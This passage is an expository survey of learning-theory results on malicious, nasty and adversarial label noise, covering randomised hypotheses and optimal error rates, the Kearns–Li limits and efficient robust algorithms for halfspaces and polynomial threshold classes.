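The adversary does not need to see the sample either. Under agnostic noise, it can decide in advance to give every candidate with 45 a random result. The corrupted labels then differ from the truth for 10% of candidates, which is within the noise rate, and the learner gets the same useless labels.

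These results, together with the ones for malicious noise, show how the two powers interact. At a noise rate of 10%, the lowest errors that a learner with a deterministic rule can approach are:

| | Chance picks the examples | The adversary picks the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only labels can change | 0% | 20% |
| Inputs and labels can change | 11.1% | 20% |

An adversary that can choose which examples to corrupt can pick ones already at the disputed input, whereas an adversary given randomly chosen examples has to move most of them there.

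This matters when deciding which part of the data to protect. Suppose an exam board could verify every score but not every pass or fail. If errors fall on candidates at random, verified scores let the learner get arbitrarily close to the true pass mark, even if a malicious clerk decides what to write in each case. If the clerk can choose the candidates, the limit stays at 20% even with verified scores. Comparing the scores with the known distribution would not expose the clerk, because the scores are all genuine.

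The 20% depends on one score being very common. Blanc considers the lower bound unsatisfactory partly for this reason, and shows that even deterministic rules can do better when no single input has a substantial probability. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the true mark is either 40 or 60, and the adversary randomises the results of everyone in between. A learner that chooses 50 is wrong about only 10% of candidates in either case. But disagreement minimisation might not choose 50. Every mark from 40 to 60 disagrees with about 10% of the results, so which one fits best depends on chance variation in the sample, and an adversary who sees the sample can easily make the wrong end of that range fit best.

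## Predictions that flip coins, and the errors they make possible

The limits of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise apply only to deterministic hypotheses. A randomised hypothesis may flip a coin to label each candidate, and its error is the probability of a wrong label over both the choice of candidate and the coin flip.

In the example behind the 2η limit, 20% of candidates score 45 and the pass mark is either 40 or 50. Flipping a fair coin to predict whether each candidate with a 45 passes reduces the worst-case error from 20% to 10%. In the malicious-noise version at the same noise rate, it reduces the worst-case error from 11.1% to 5.6%.

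Other odds would not help. If the rule passes a 45 with probability q, its error is 20% × (1 − q) under one mark and 20% × q under the other. These add up to 20%, so one of them is at least 10%.

In this example, flipping a coin for each candidate gives the same average error, 10%, as picking one of the two marks at random. But a learner that picks one mark mislabels 20% of candidates half of the time, and PAC learning requires a guarantee that holds with high probability. Flipping separately for each candidate avoids that risk. Blanc adds that a randomised rule is equivalent to one that reports probabilities, which are more useful than yes-or-no predictions in uncertain settings such as weather forecasting.

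### Do Kearns and Li's limits cover coin flips?

Kearns and Li define error for deterministic rules, and their four-input proof contradicts their remark that all their results also hold for rules that flip coins. In that proof, the four scores are 40, 55, 70 and 90, and the passing range is either 30 to 60 or 50 to 80. At a noise rate of 1/11, the learner cannot tell whether 40 or 70 is a pass. The proof assumes that a rule that disagrees with the target on any of the four scores errs on at least 10% of the genuine passes or 10% of the genuine fails. But a rule that passes 55, fails 90 and flips a coin for 40 and 70 has an error of only 5% on the passes and 5% on the fails, whichever range is correct.

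The theorem itself also fails for randomised rules. One counterexample is a class that contains only these two rules, on only these four scores, with a learner that knows the noise rate is 1/11. If the target is "30 to 60", a 70 appears among the passes, or a 40 among the fails, only when the adversary puts it there, and each happens at most once in 11 requests. If either appears clearly more often, the learner can rule out "30 to 60". It can test "50 to 80" in the same way.

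If neither rule can be eliminated, the disputed score makes up at most about 1/11 of the examples from each source, and so at most about 10% of the genuine ones. Flipping a coin for 40 and 70 then gives an error of at most about 5% on each source, whatever the distributions. According to the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error below 10% at this noise rate.

The remark is nearly right for learners that see only positive examples. In the visa problem, where one of 20 items is compulsory, a learner could accept each incomplete application with probability 5%. It would then wrongly reject 9.5% of genuine approvals and wrongly accept 5% of genuine rejections, so both errors would be below the supposed limit of 10%. Raising the acceptance probability reduces the first error and increases the second until both are about 9.1%, so flipping coins lowers the limit only slightly.

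### Half the old limit, with a very large sample

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, even if it flips coins to make predictions. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* states the result as a limit on the noise rate, which coin flips raise from ε/(1 + ε) to 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For an error below 10%, the limit rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

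They could approach the new floor only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which let the learner memorise each input's label. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, their method reached an error of 6/7 of η/(1 − η). At a noise rate of 10%, this is 9.5%, compared with 11.1% for deterministic rules and a floor of 5.6%. The method also involves a hard combinatorial problem, and Blanc notes that it does not appear to become efficient even if the learner can minimise disagreements quickly.

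Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a learner could reach the floor with a reasonable number of examples, and said the question did not seem easy to answer.

### The optimal errors

Blanc answered the question in April 2026 and also found the optimal errors for nasty noise and adversarial label noise. For nasty noise, Bshouty and colleagues had shown that randomised rules cannot get their error below the noise rate η, but nobody had a general method that beat 2η. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) described an error below 2η as impossible in general, which is true only of deterministic rules.

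The table gives the optimal errors at a noise rate of 10%. Δ is the excess error over the optimum that the user will accept, d is the VC dimension, and the sample sizes for randomised rules leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise model | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 5.6% | d/Δ² |
| Nasty, any distribution of inputs | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% | d/Δ² |
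| Nasty, known distribution | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/Δ² |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/Δ⁴ |

### One rule that works for every possible target

The learner cannot tell which examples are corrupt. But if a particular rule c in the class were the target, every example that c contradicts would have to be corrupt. For malicious noise, Blanc therefore looks for a randomised rule h that satisfies the following condition for every c in the class at once:

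expected mistakes of h on the examples c agrees with ≤ ½ × number of examples c contradicts.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 examples and a noise rate of 10%. The true target is inconsistent with at most about 100 of them, so h makes at most about 50 mistakes on the examples that are consistent with the target. Those examples include all of the roughly 900 genuine ones, which are a random sample of the population, so the error of h is at most about 50/900, or 5.6%.

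Blanc turns the condition into a loss, a number that the learner tries to keep at or below zero for every c:

loss(c, h) = (4 × mistakes − 2 × contradictions) / number of examples.

The proof that a single h can achieve this for every c uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. The theorem applies because the loss is linear in the probabilities h assigns. It reduces the problem to finding, for each probability distribution over the rules c, some h whose average loss is at most zero. This is much easier because h can depend on the distribution.

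Suppose a share w of the rules, weighted by their probabilities, passes a certain score, and h passes it with probability q. An example with that score and the label "pass" contributes 2w(1 − q) − (1 − w) to half of the average loss, before dividing by the number of examples. An example with the label "fail" contributes 2(1 − w)q − w. Neither contribution is positive as long as

1 − (1 − w)/(2w) ≤ q ≤ w/(2(1 − w)).

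If the rules are evenly split on a score, h must flip a fair coin. If 60% pass it, h must pass it with a probability between 66.7% and 75%. If 90% pass it, the probability must be at least 94.4%.

Following one randomly drawn rule would pass the score with only 60% probability in the second case, which is too low. Blanc's learner instead draws seven rules and takes a majority vote, which raises 60% to 71%. When the rules are almost evenly split, a vote of seven exaggerates the majority slightly too much and a vote of five too little. The final rule therefore uses a vote of seven with probability 16/19 and a single rule with probability 3/19.

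Using so few rules keeps the sample size down, because the class of all majority votes of seven rules has a VC dimension at most a constant factor above d. About d/Δ² examples are enough, or about d/Δ if the user accepts an error of 0.51 × η/(1 − η) instead of exactly half of η/(1 − η).

### Finding that rule with a disagreement minimiser

The learner finds h by building a mixture of rules from the class, starting with any one rule. In round t, it uses the voting method to convert the mixture into a randomised rule h, then looks for the rule c with the highest loss. If that loss is at most Δ, it outputs h. Otherwise it adds c to the mixture with weight 2/(t + 2) and scales down the other weights.

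Finding c is a weighted version of disagreement minimisation. An example has weight 1 if h is certain to agree with its label, weight 3 if h is certain to disagree, and an intermediate weight otherwise. The rule with the highest loss is the one for which the examples it contradicts have the lowest total weight. An ordinary disagreement minimiser can approximately find this rule from a new sample in which each example is drawn in proportion to its weight.

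Suppose the data consist of nine passes at a score of 80, one pass at 45 and one fail at 45, and the pass mark is either 40 or 50. If the learner starts with a pass mark of 40, its first rule passes every 45. The pass mark of 50 then has the highest loss and gets a weight of two thirds, after which the pass mark of 40 has the highest loss. The share of the mixture that passes a 45 starts at 100%, moves to 33%, 67%, 40%, 60% and 43%, and approaches 50%, the same as a fair coin.

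Blanc proves that the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/Δ by showing that the steps match those of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of convex optimisation. He got the idea for this connection from ChatGPT-5.

### Why nasty noise costs more

The same algorithm achieves an error rate of 3η/2 under nasty noise. With 1,000 examples and a noise rate of 10%, the learned rule still makes at most about 50 mistakes on the 900 genuine examples that remain. But the adversary chose which 100 to remove, and the rule may be wrong about all of those too, which would bring the total to about 150 mistakes on the original 1,000.

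Blanc's lower bound shows that this is unavoidable if the learner does not know the distribution of inputs. Suppose the learner must find out which of 1,003 mushroom species are edible, and cannot infer anything about one species from another. Of every 10,000 mushrooms in the forest, 992 belong to species A, 1,000 to species B, and eight to each of the other 1,001 species.

The adversary turns 992 of the 1,000 examples of species B into examples of species A with the wrong label, and mislabels the other eight. The learner's sample now has 992 correct and 992 wrong labels for species A, and eight consistently labeled examples of every other species.

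For species A, the learner can only flip a coin, which adds about 5% to its error. It has no more reason to doubt the labels of species B than those of the 1,001 rare species. If it trusts the labels, it misclassifies every mushroom of species B, which adds another 10%, for a total of 15%. To avoid this, it would have to doubt the labels of all 1,002 species equally. That would add more error than it removed, because the correctly labelled species make up 80% of the forest and species B only 10%.

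### What knowing the distribution adds

A learner that knows how common each species is would expect 1,000 examples of species B but find only eight. It could then ignore those eight labels and flip a coin for species B as well as species A, which reduces the error to 10%.

For each rule c, Blanc's general method computes how much of the data the adversary must have changed if c is the target. It then searches for a randomised rule whose error against each c is at most the amount computed for that c.

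Counting contradictions is not enough to estimate these changes, because an adversary who replaces every 45 with "80, pass" leaves none. Comparing the inputs with the known distribution would reveal this attack, but it would miss an adversary who changes only labels. Blanc combines the two checks. For a set F of inputs, he calculates

(share of examples that are in F or contradict c) − (true probability of F)

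and uses the set that gives the largest difference. If c is the target and the sample is clean, the difference is close to zero, as long as the sets come from a simple enough family. Each corrupted example can raise it by at most one example's share of the data. If 10% of candidates score 45 and the adversary has replaced them all, taking F to be the score of 80 gives 100% − 90%, so the adversary must have changed about 10% of the data, whether the pass mark is 40 or 50.

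The learner can use about d/Δ⁴ unlabelled examples instead of an exact description of the distribution, provided nobody has tampered with them. In the forest, a reliable survey of which species grow there would reduce the lowest possible error from 15% to 10%, even if it did not record which were edible.

Blanc's learner for this case searches through every possible rule, and he left open whether a disagreement minimiser could make it efficient. In September 2026, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues showed in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that it can. Their algorithm also achieves an error of η plus a small excess, and it runs in polynomial time apart from the calls to the minimiser. However, its bound on the number of labelled examples grows as 1/Δ⁴ instead of 1/Δ².

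### Label noise and a condition from research on fairness

When the adversary can change only labels, the inputs in the sample are genuine, so the learner can use them to see what the distribution looks like. The optimal error is again η. Blanc's learner finds a randomised rule that disagrees with each c in the class at a rate no higher than the fraction of sample labels that c contradicts, plus a small excess. The target contradicts only about a fraction η of the labels, so the rule disagrees with the target at a rate of at most η plus a small excess, as required.

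This condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which researchers in algorithmic fairness developed as a test for biased predictions. A predictor is multiaccurate for a class if its errors are not correlated with any rule in the class. For example, if the class includes rules for group membership, the average prediction for each group has to be close to the group's average recorded label.

Write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, let y be the recorded label, and let h(x) be the average prediction for input x. Multiaccuracy requires that, for every c in the class,

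E[c(x)(y − h(x))] ≤ τ,

where E means the average over the data and τ is a small tolerance. The predictor disagrees with c with probability (1 − E[c(x)h(x)])/2, and the recorded labels disagree with c with probability (1 − E[c(x)y])/2. The first probability minus the second is E[c(x)(y − h(x))]/2. So a predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance τ exactly when its error against each c exceeds the share of labels that c contradicts by at most τ/2.

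Existing algorithms for multiaccuracy therefore also protect against adversarial label noise. Blanc shows that if a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated, it can be adjusted to give optimal results for malicious noise and distribution-free nasty noise too. When a predictor is calibrated, about 70% of the inputs it gives a 70% chance of passing, for example, are labeled "pass". This approach needs more examples than his direct method.

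### Why the learner needs votes, and why one learner is not enough

Disagreement minimisation always outputs a rule from the class, and it is optimal among deterministic methods for all these kinds of noise. Blanc proves that randomised learners cannot reach the optimal errors if they must always output a rule from the class, and that no single randomised learner is optimal for all these kinds of noise.

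Choosing at random among rules from the class is not enough. Suppose exactly one of ten lottery tickets wins, and each rule in the class names a different winner. The data contain all ten tickets equally often, always labeled "loses". If the winning ticket never occurs naturally, a malicious adversary with a noise rate of 10% can produce these data by planting that ticket with a false label.

The learner cannot tell which ticket wins, but every rule in the class labels one ticket a winner. The learner's best mixture of rules picks each ticket with probability 10%, which gives an error of 10%, well above the optimum of 5.6%. A majority vote of seven different rules labels every ticket a loser. No rule in the class does this, but the vote makes no mistakes on the tickets that occur naturally.

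Blanc's other result is that no single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and adversarial label noise. Suppose 70% of the data are passes at 80, 20% are passes at 45 and 10% are fails at 45. There are two possible explanations:

- A malicious adversary with a noise rate of 10% planted the fails. Genuine 45s are then passes and make up 22.2% of candidates. To keep the error at or below 5.6%, the learned rule must pass a 45 with probability at least 75%.
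- An adversary who can change only labels, with a noise rate of 20%, turned fails into passes. Genuine 45s are then fails and make up 30% of candidates. To keep the error at or below 20%, the learned rule must pass a 45 with probability at most 66.7%.

No rule satisfies both requirements. The argument assumes that the learner does not know the noise rate, because the two rates differ, and Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise does not use the rate. The algorithm is still a reasonable choice when the type of noise is unknown, because its error under adversarial label noise is at most about 3η/2, which is above the optimum of η but below the 2η of deterministic rules.

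### When a deterministic rule can do as well

A learner can often turn a randomised rule into a deterministic one by flipping the coin once for each input, in advance, and keeping the result. Suppose the disputed 20% of candidates are spread evenly over 2,000 different inputs. The fixed results will be wrong for about half of those inputs, and the error will almost certainly be between 9.3% and 10.7%. If all the disputed candidates have the same score, they share a single coin flip, and the error is either zero or 20%.

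Blanc calls very common inputs "heavy points" and proves that they are the only obstacle to this conversion. If no input has probability above p, fixing the coins adds at most on the order of √(p ln(1/δ)) to the error, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can calculate the result of each coin flip from the input and a short random seed, so it does not have to store a result for every possible input.

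Blanc argues that heavy points matter little in practice because a learner can memorise their labels. Memorising fails if the adversary has made half of those labels false, as in the proof of the 2η limit. But a heavy point is a single input, so one reliable check would establish the true label for everyone who shares it.

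## What fast algorithms can tolerate

Disagreement minimisation reaches the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee under both malicious and nasty noise, but finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or efficient, if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as d² or d³, where d is now the number of features in an input. For many classes, the known fast algorithms tolerate far less noise than the limits allow, unless the clean data satisfy certain assumptions.

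### Running a noise-free learner until it gets a clean sample

Suppose a visa application succeeds if it includes every compulsory item on a form with 60 items, and the learner has to find out which items are compulsory. If all the examples are correct, the learner can start by treating all 60 as compulsory and cross out each item that some approved application lacks. The resulting checklist fits every example and takes almost no time to compute. But if the adversary plants just one false example, an approved application with no items, the learner crosses out the whole list and approves everyone.

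Kearns and Li found a way to make any fast algorithm that learns from noise-free examples tolerate some malicious noise. They run it on many separate samples, until at least one of them probably contains no corrupted examples. If the algorithm needs m examples, a sample is clean with probability (1 − η)^m, where η is the noise rate. When η is (ln m)/m, this probability is roughly 1/m, so the number of runs needed is polynomial in m. The clean samples cannot be identified directly, so the method tests all the resulting rules on further examples and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest.

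For a final error below 10%, Kearns and Li require each run to produce a rule with an error of at most 1.25%, with a success probability of one half. With 60 items, each run needs about 3,400 examples, so (ln m)/m is 0.24%. About one sample in 3,400 is clean, so 27,000 runs give a 98% chance that at least one clean sample produces an accurate rule. In the test, that rule disagrees with at most about 1.5% of the examples, while a rule with an error of 10% disagrees with about 10%.

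Relying on a single sample to be clean would require a noise rate well below 1/3,400, or 0.03%. The repetition raises the tolerable rate about eightfold, to 0.24%, but the limit without regard to running time is 9.1%, almost 40 times higher.

### Checklists and the set cover problem

Fast learners can come much closer to the limit for some classes. Suppose approval depends only on how many items an application includes. The rule need not be simple; 10 to 20 items might be enough while 21 is too many. For each number of items, the learner can choose whichever label is more common in the data. This minimises disagreements with the data, and Kearns and Li show that it tolerates a noise rate of ε/8. It needs at most a constant factor more examples than learning without noise.

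Checklists are harder because the items interact. Kearns and Li connect them to set cover, a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation. Each set has a weight, and the task is to choose sets that together contain every element while keeping the total weight as low as possible. For example, a client might need to hire contractors who have all the necessary skills between them, for the lowest total fees. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm that always finds the best solution.

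In the visa problem, each item corresponds to the set of rejected applications that lack it. A checklist accounts for all the rejections if every rejected application lacks at least one item on the list. Each item also carries a penalty, because including it makes the checklist contradict every approved application without that item. The learner must therefore find the set of items that covers the rejections with the smallest total penalty.

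A greedy method works reasonably well: keep adding the item with the lowest cost per newly covered rejection. Kearns and Li adapted it to leave a small fraction of the rejections uncovered, since some may be corrupted. They proved that with m rejections, its cost is at most 2H(m) + 3 times the lowest possible, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 1,000 rejections, this factor is about 18. If at most s of the n items are compulsory, the resulting learner tolerates a noise rate of order

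ε/(s log(s log(n)/ε)),

which hardly depends on how many irrelevant items the form contains.

Kearns and Li also proved a result in the opposite direction. If a fast learner always outputs a checklist and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r, it can also find a set cover whose total weight is at most 2r times the minimum. To prove this, they turn any set cover problem into visa data. Each element becomes a rejected application that lacks exactly the items whose sets contain that element. Nearly all approved applications are complete. The rest lack one item each, and items whose sets have more weight are missing more often.

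If the compulsory items are those in the lowest-cost cover, any approved application that lacks one of them must be corrupted, so the noise rate equals the cost of that cover. A learner that tolerates this rate has to find a checklist that accounts for all the rejections and contradicts few approvals, and the items on such a checklist form a low-cost cover. When Kearns and Li wrote, nobody knew a fast algorithm that beat the greedy method's logarithmic factor, so a fast checklist learner that tolerated a rate close to ε would also have been a breakthrough on set cover.

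For every class, a fast algorithm that gets within a factor r of the fewest disagreements with the sample yields a fast learner that tolerates a malicious error rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, a fast learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r yields a fast algorithm that gets within a factor 2r of the fewest disagreements, provided the learner outputs a rule from the class.

### Halfspaces

The most studied class here is halfspaces, also called linear separators. A halfspace multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A university might admit applicants this way, using a weighted total of their marks in several subjects. A pass mark is a halfspace with one feature. When all the examples are correct, linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits them.

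For an arbitrary input distribution, Kearns and Li's conversion tolerates a malicious noise rate of about ε/d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of features. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) describes another method with this rate and credits it to Kannan. If no halfspace fits the whole sample, then no halfspace fits some group of d + 1 examples within it, so at least one example in that group must be corrupted. The learner deletes the group and repeats until a halfspace fits everything left. It loses at most d genuine examples for each corrupted one, so at noise rate η its error is at most about ηd. With 100 features, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% this way therefore requires a noise rate of at most about 0.1%.

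Klivans, Long and Servedio improved on this by assuming that the clean inputs are spread evenly over the sphere of radius 1 around the origin and that the boundary passes through the origin. A simple learner reverses the direction of every failing example and averages all the examples. The average points towards the passing side, so its coordinates can serve as the weights.

In high dimensions, a small amount of corruption can defeat this averaging. With a million features, a typical input lies only about 0.0008 from the boundary, so genuine examples move the average only that far towards the correct side. If the adversary controls 1% of the examples, puts them all at the point furthest into the failing side and labels them as passes, they move the average 0.01 in the wrong direction. The learned rule then points backwards and misclassifies nearly every input.

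But to have this much effect, the corrupted examples have to lie along a common direction, which makes them detectable. In clean data with a million features, the variance along any direction is one millionth. The planted examples raise it to about one hundredth along their own direction. Klivans, Long and Servedio therefore use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is above 10 log(m)/d, where m is the sample size and d is the number of features, the learner deletes every example whose squared distance from the origin along that direction is at least 10 log(m)/d. It then repeats the search. Each round deletes at least 4m log(m)/d corrupted examples and at most 6d log m genuine ones, so in a large sample almost all the deleted examples are corrupted.

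Some corrupted examples may remain, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a fraction η of the examples can now shift the average by at most about √(η log(m)/d). The genuine examples contribute about 1/√d, so the factor √d cancels and the ratio of the shift to this contribution is √(η log m). To keep the error below ε, this ratio must be at most about ε, so the tolerable noise rate is of order ε²/log(d/ε).

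The best earlier rate for this distribution was of order ε/(d log(d/ε))^(1/4), which falls much faster as d grows. However, the factor ε² makes the new rate small when ε is small. For an error of 10%, ignoring constants, the new rate exceeds the old one only above about 100 million features.

The same approach works for isotropic log-concave distributions, a broad family with thin tails that includes bell curves and uniform distributions over convex shapes. For these distributions, averaging produces a rule only somewhat better than guessing, so Klivans, Long and Servedio combine many such rules by smooth boosting, which gives more weight to difficult examples but never very much to any single one. Boosting adds another factor of ε, and the tolerable noise rate falls to order ε³/log²(d/ε).

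According to Shen's *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), Awasthi, Balcan and Long were the first to tolerate a noise rate of order ε for these distributions, which matches the Kearns–Li limit up to a constant factor. Their algorithm lowers the weights of suspicious examples instead of deleting them, and repeats this step as it refines its rule. Diakonikolas and colleagues later reached the same order for nasty noise when the inputs follow a bell curve.

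### A noise rate that does not shrink with the error

Shen went further and found a fast algorithm that tolerates a fixed rate of malicious noise, however small the target error ε. This seems to contradict Kearns and Li, whose limit on the noise rate, ε/(1 + ε), goes to zero with ε.

This is because their limit has to hold for every distribution of inputs. Their adversary needs two possible targets that disagree on only a fraction ε of the population, so that it can outnumber the genuine examples in that fraction. Shen excludes such pairs by assuming that the population consists of a few dense clusters and that the true boundary stays well away from all of them.

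Suppose half of all candidates score between 20 and 30 and half between 70 and 80, and the learner knows that the pass mark is not inside either group. Any two possible pass marks that give any candidate a different result then do so for at least half of the population. The learner can take a majority vote within each group. To tie or win a vote, the adversary needs at least as many false results as there are genuine ones in that group, which requires η ≥ (1 − η)/2, or a noise rate of at least one third. Below that rate, the learner can reach zero error. Kearns and Li's formula also gives one third for ε = 50%, the share of candidates in one group.

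With many features, the learner does not know where the clusters are, so it cannot take these votes directly. Shen's algorithm first lowers the weights of examples that contribute to an unusually large variance in any direction. It then finds the halfspace with the lowest weighted hinge loss, a penalty for examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the boundary cancel out. If the halfspace misclassified a typical clean input, the many clean examples near that input would all pull the boundary the same way. The reweighting limits the pull of the corrupted examples, so they could not cancel this, and the loss would not be at its minimum.

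Shen's assumptions are demanding. For an error of 10%, the distance between the boundary and every clean input must be at least about 48 times the largest standard deviation the model allows within a cluster. The noise rate in the theorem is only 2⁻³², about one in 4 billion. The advance is that this rate stays constant as the error target ε shrinks, but it exceeds Kearns and Li's limit only for targets below one in 4 billion. Shen says that he made little effort to improve the constant, but that his approach cannot bring it close to one half.

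In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Zeng and Shen (2026) prove that their algorithm tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻²⁸ under similar assumptions. They remark that more careful calculations would give 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, which is about 0.05% for two clusters. The algorithm learns halfspaces in which only s of the d features matter. It adds a limit on the total size of the weights, which favours rules that use few features. With this limit, the number of examples needed grows as s² log⁵ d, while for Shen's original algorithm it grows slightly faster than d.

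| Assumption about clean inputs | Tolerable malicious noise rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | order ε/d | Kearns and Li |
| Uniform in all directions | order ε²/log(d/ε) | Klivans, Long and Servedio |
| Isotropic log-concave | order ε³/log²(d/ε) | Klivans, Long and Servedio |
| Isotropic log-concave | order ε | Awasthi, Balcan and Long |
| Dense clusters far from the boundary | 2⁻³² | Shen |
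| The same, with few relevant features | 2⁻²⁸ | Zeng and Shen |

### Why one distant point can ruin a polynomial fit

Halfspaces are too simple for many problems. For example, a rule that requires an applicant to meet several weighted criteria at once is an intersection of halfspaces. A general way to learn such rules is to write "pass" as +1 and "fail" as −1, fit a polynomial to the labels, and predict a pass wherever the polynomial exceeds some threshold. If a low-degree polynomial approximates the target well, the learner can find a good fit in reasonable time, since a polynomial of degree ℓ in d features has only about d^ℓ coefficients.

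Fitting a polynomial to the data works well when an adversary can change only labels. Flipping a label changes it by 2, so the polynomial that approximates the target still has fairly low total error on the corrupted data. The method fails when the adversary can also choose inputs.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the pass mark is the average, and x is how many standard deviations a candidate is above it. The cubic polynomial closest to the pass–fail rule in average squared error is roughly 1.2x − 0.13x³. It has the correct sign for more than 99% of candidates. On 10,000 genuine results, its absolute errors add up to at most about 5,100. If the adversary plants a single pass at x = 100, the polynomial's value there is about −130,000 instead of +1. That one error is 25 times as large as all the others combined, so the learner would instead choose a polynomial that fits the planted result,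 even if it is much less accurate on real candidates.

A learner could discard extreme scores if inputs had only one feature, but with many features, each coordinate of a planted input can look ordinary while some polynomial that combines them takes an enormous value. Researchers therefore long believed that polynomial approximation protected only against label noise. Klivans and colleagues showed in 2025 that it also works under nasty noise if the learner first filters the inputs.

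### Filtering with polynomials

The filter needs a reference set of unlabelled inputs that are certain to come from the clean distribution. It works as follows:

1. Collect all polynomials of a chosen degree whose average absolute value on the reference set is very small. Delete any training input on which one of them takes an extreme value.
2. Find the polynomial in this collection with the largest total over the remaining training inputs. If even this total is small, stop.
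3. Otherwise, find a threshold that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least twice as often on the training inputs as on the reference inputs. Delete the training inputs above it and return to step 2.

Each round deletes at least one input, so the process ends. Clean training inputs exceed the threshold about as often as reference inputs do, so at most about half of the deleted inputs are clean.

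The filter works even though the learner does not know which polynomial p approximates the target. Because the target's values are always +1 or −1, p² is close to 1 on most clean inputs, so p² − 1 is close to zero there and belongs to the filter's collection. After filtering, the total of p² − 1 over the remaining inputs is small, so p cannot take enormous values on the corrupted inputs that remain. On average, those inputs do little more damage than flipped labels would, and the learner can fit a polynomial as it would under label noise.

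The final error is at most 2η plus a small excess, the best possible for a deterministic rule. Suppose the adversary replaces 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the filter deletes 400 of the replacements along with about 400 clean examples. The learned rule can then be wrong about the 600 surviving replacements, the 400 deleted clean examples, and the 1,000 original examples that the adversary removed. On the original 10,000 examples, the total is about 2,000 mistakes, or 20%, which is 2η.

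Klivans and colleagues compare running times for an excess error of 0.1. The table leaves out constants and, for monotone functions, logarithmic factors in the exponents. The last column uses a different noise model, in which the adversary adds as many examples as there are clean ones.

| Class | Label noise | Nasty noise | Adversary doubles the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^(log k) | d^(log k) | d^(k⁶) |
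| Thresholded polynomials of degree k | d^(k²) | d^(k²) | d to a power that depends only on k |
| Monotone functions | 2^(√d) | 2^(√d) | at least 2^d |

A function is monotone if adding an item to an application can never turn an approval into a rejection. For all three classes, the bounds for nasty noise match those for label noise. The previous algorithm for intersections of k halfspaces under nasty noise had k⁶ (a million when k is ten) in the exponent instead of log k, and it guaranteed only that the error would be at most 4η plus the excess.

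Because the table fixes the excess error ε, it doesn't show how the running times for intersections of halfspaces depend on ε. The exponent of d grows as 1/ε⁴ under label noise and as 1/ε⁸ under nasty noise. At ε = 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and 100 million. Both running times are polynomial in d for fixed k and ε, but neither bound is small enough to be practical.

The method also works only for known distributions that are hypercontractive, meaning that polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. All log-concave distributions, including bell curves, qualify, as do uniformly random bit strings. Klivans and colleagues point to strong evidence that, without an assumption about the distribution, no fast algorithm can learn even halfspaces well from noisy data.

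### When most of the data come from the adversary

The last column of the table covers what Klivans and colleagues call heavy contamination. The adversary sees the clean sample and can then add examples, making the dataset up to Q times its original size. At Q = 10, nine tenths of the data may be adversarial. Unlike in the nasty noise model, the adversary cannot remove clean examples.

No learner could guarantee low error if the added examples consistently supported a false rule, so the guarantee depends on how well the best rule in the class fits the whole data set. If that rule contradicts a fraction opt of all the examples, the learned rule's error on clean data is at most Q × opt plus a small excess. Q × opt is the number of examples the best rule contradicts, divided by the number of clean examples.

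Suppose there are 1,000 genuine exam results and the adversary adds 9,000. If some pass mark contradicts only 50 of the 10,000, the learned rule's error is at most about 5%. If every pass mark contradicts at least 1,000, the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The result is most useful when the added examples are mostly correct but have unusual inputs. Even correctly labelled additions can mislead an algorithm that relies on a particular input distribution.

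Klivans and colleagues prove that, for any nontrivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q × opt. If 100 of the 1,000 genuine candidates score 45, the adversary can add 100 results at 45 with the opposite label. The best rule then contradicts 100 examples, so Q × opt is 10%. A learner that picks one label for 45 may misclassify 10% of candidates, and one that flips a coin misclassifies 5% on average.

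The filter must be much more selective in this setting, because deleting one clean input for each corrupted one could remove every clean input. It therefore deletes inputs above a threshold only if they are 2Q/ε times as common as in the reference set. At Q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 200, so only about one in 200 deleted inputs is clean.

A polynomial that approximates the target on average over clean inputs may be badly wrong where the adversary puts most of the data. Klivans and colleagues therefore require two polynomials that sandwich the target, one never below it and one never above it, with a small average gap on clean inputs. The gap is itself a polynomial, so the filter can keep it small on the remaining data. Both polynomials must then be close to the target there, even on adversarial inputs. Such pairs usually need a higher degree, which is why the running times in the last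 column are longer. For monotone functions, the learner needs exponentially many examples, whatever algorithm it uses.

### Is nasty noise harder for fast algorithms?

The algorithms above deal with particular classes. Blanc and colleagues asked more generally whether some fast algorithm can learn a class under nasty noise if one can learn it under malicious noise. They found that the answer depends on whether the learner must succeed for every distribution of inputs.

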